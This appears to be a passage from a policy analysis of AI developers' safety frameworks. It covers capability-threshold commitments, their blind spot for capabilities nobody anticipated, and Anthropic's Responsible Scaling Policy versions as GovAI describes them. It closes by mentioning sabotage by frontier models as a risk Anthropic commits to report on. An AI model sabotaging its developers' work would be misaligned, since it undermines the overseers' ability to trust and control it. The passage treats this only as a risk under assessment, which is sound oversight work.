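Developers' safety frameworks mostly address dangers named in advance too. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. In a typical framework, the developer commits to adding specified safeguards if a model reaches a specified level of a dangerous capability. This protects against misjudging when a listed capability will appear, provided the developer keeps testing, but not against a capability missing from the framework. The gap may carry over into law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that such frameworks have served as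 a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's framework shows both approaches. According to GovAI, the first version, from 2023, tied safeguards to defined capability levels and committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic revised the framework substantially in February 2026, and the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for risk reports and external review. The first risk report still concentrates on what Anthropic calls "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

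However, Anthropic has also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model that is clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Because the trigger is general capability, Anthropic has to write the report even if nobody predicted which abilities the new model would gain. The report is still about sabotage, though, which is a danger people have already identified.
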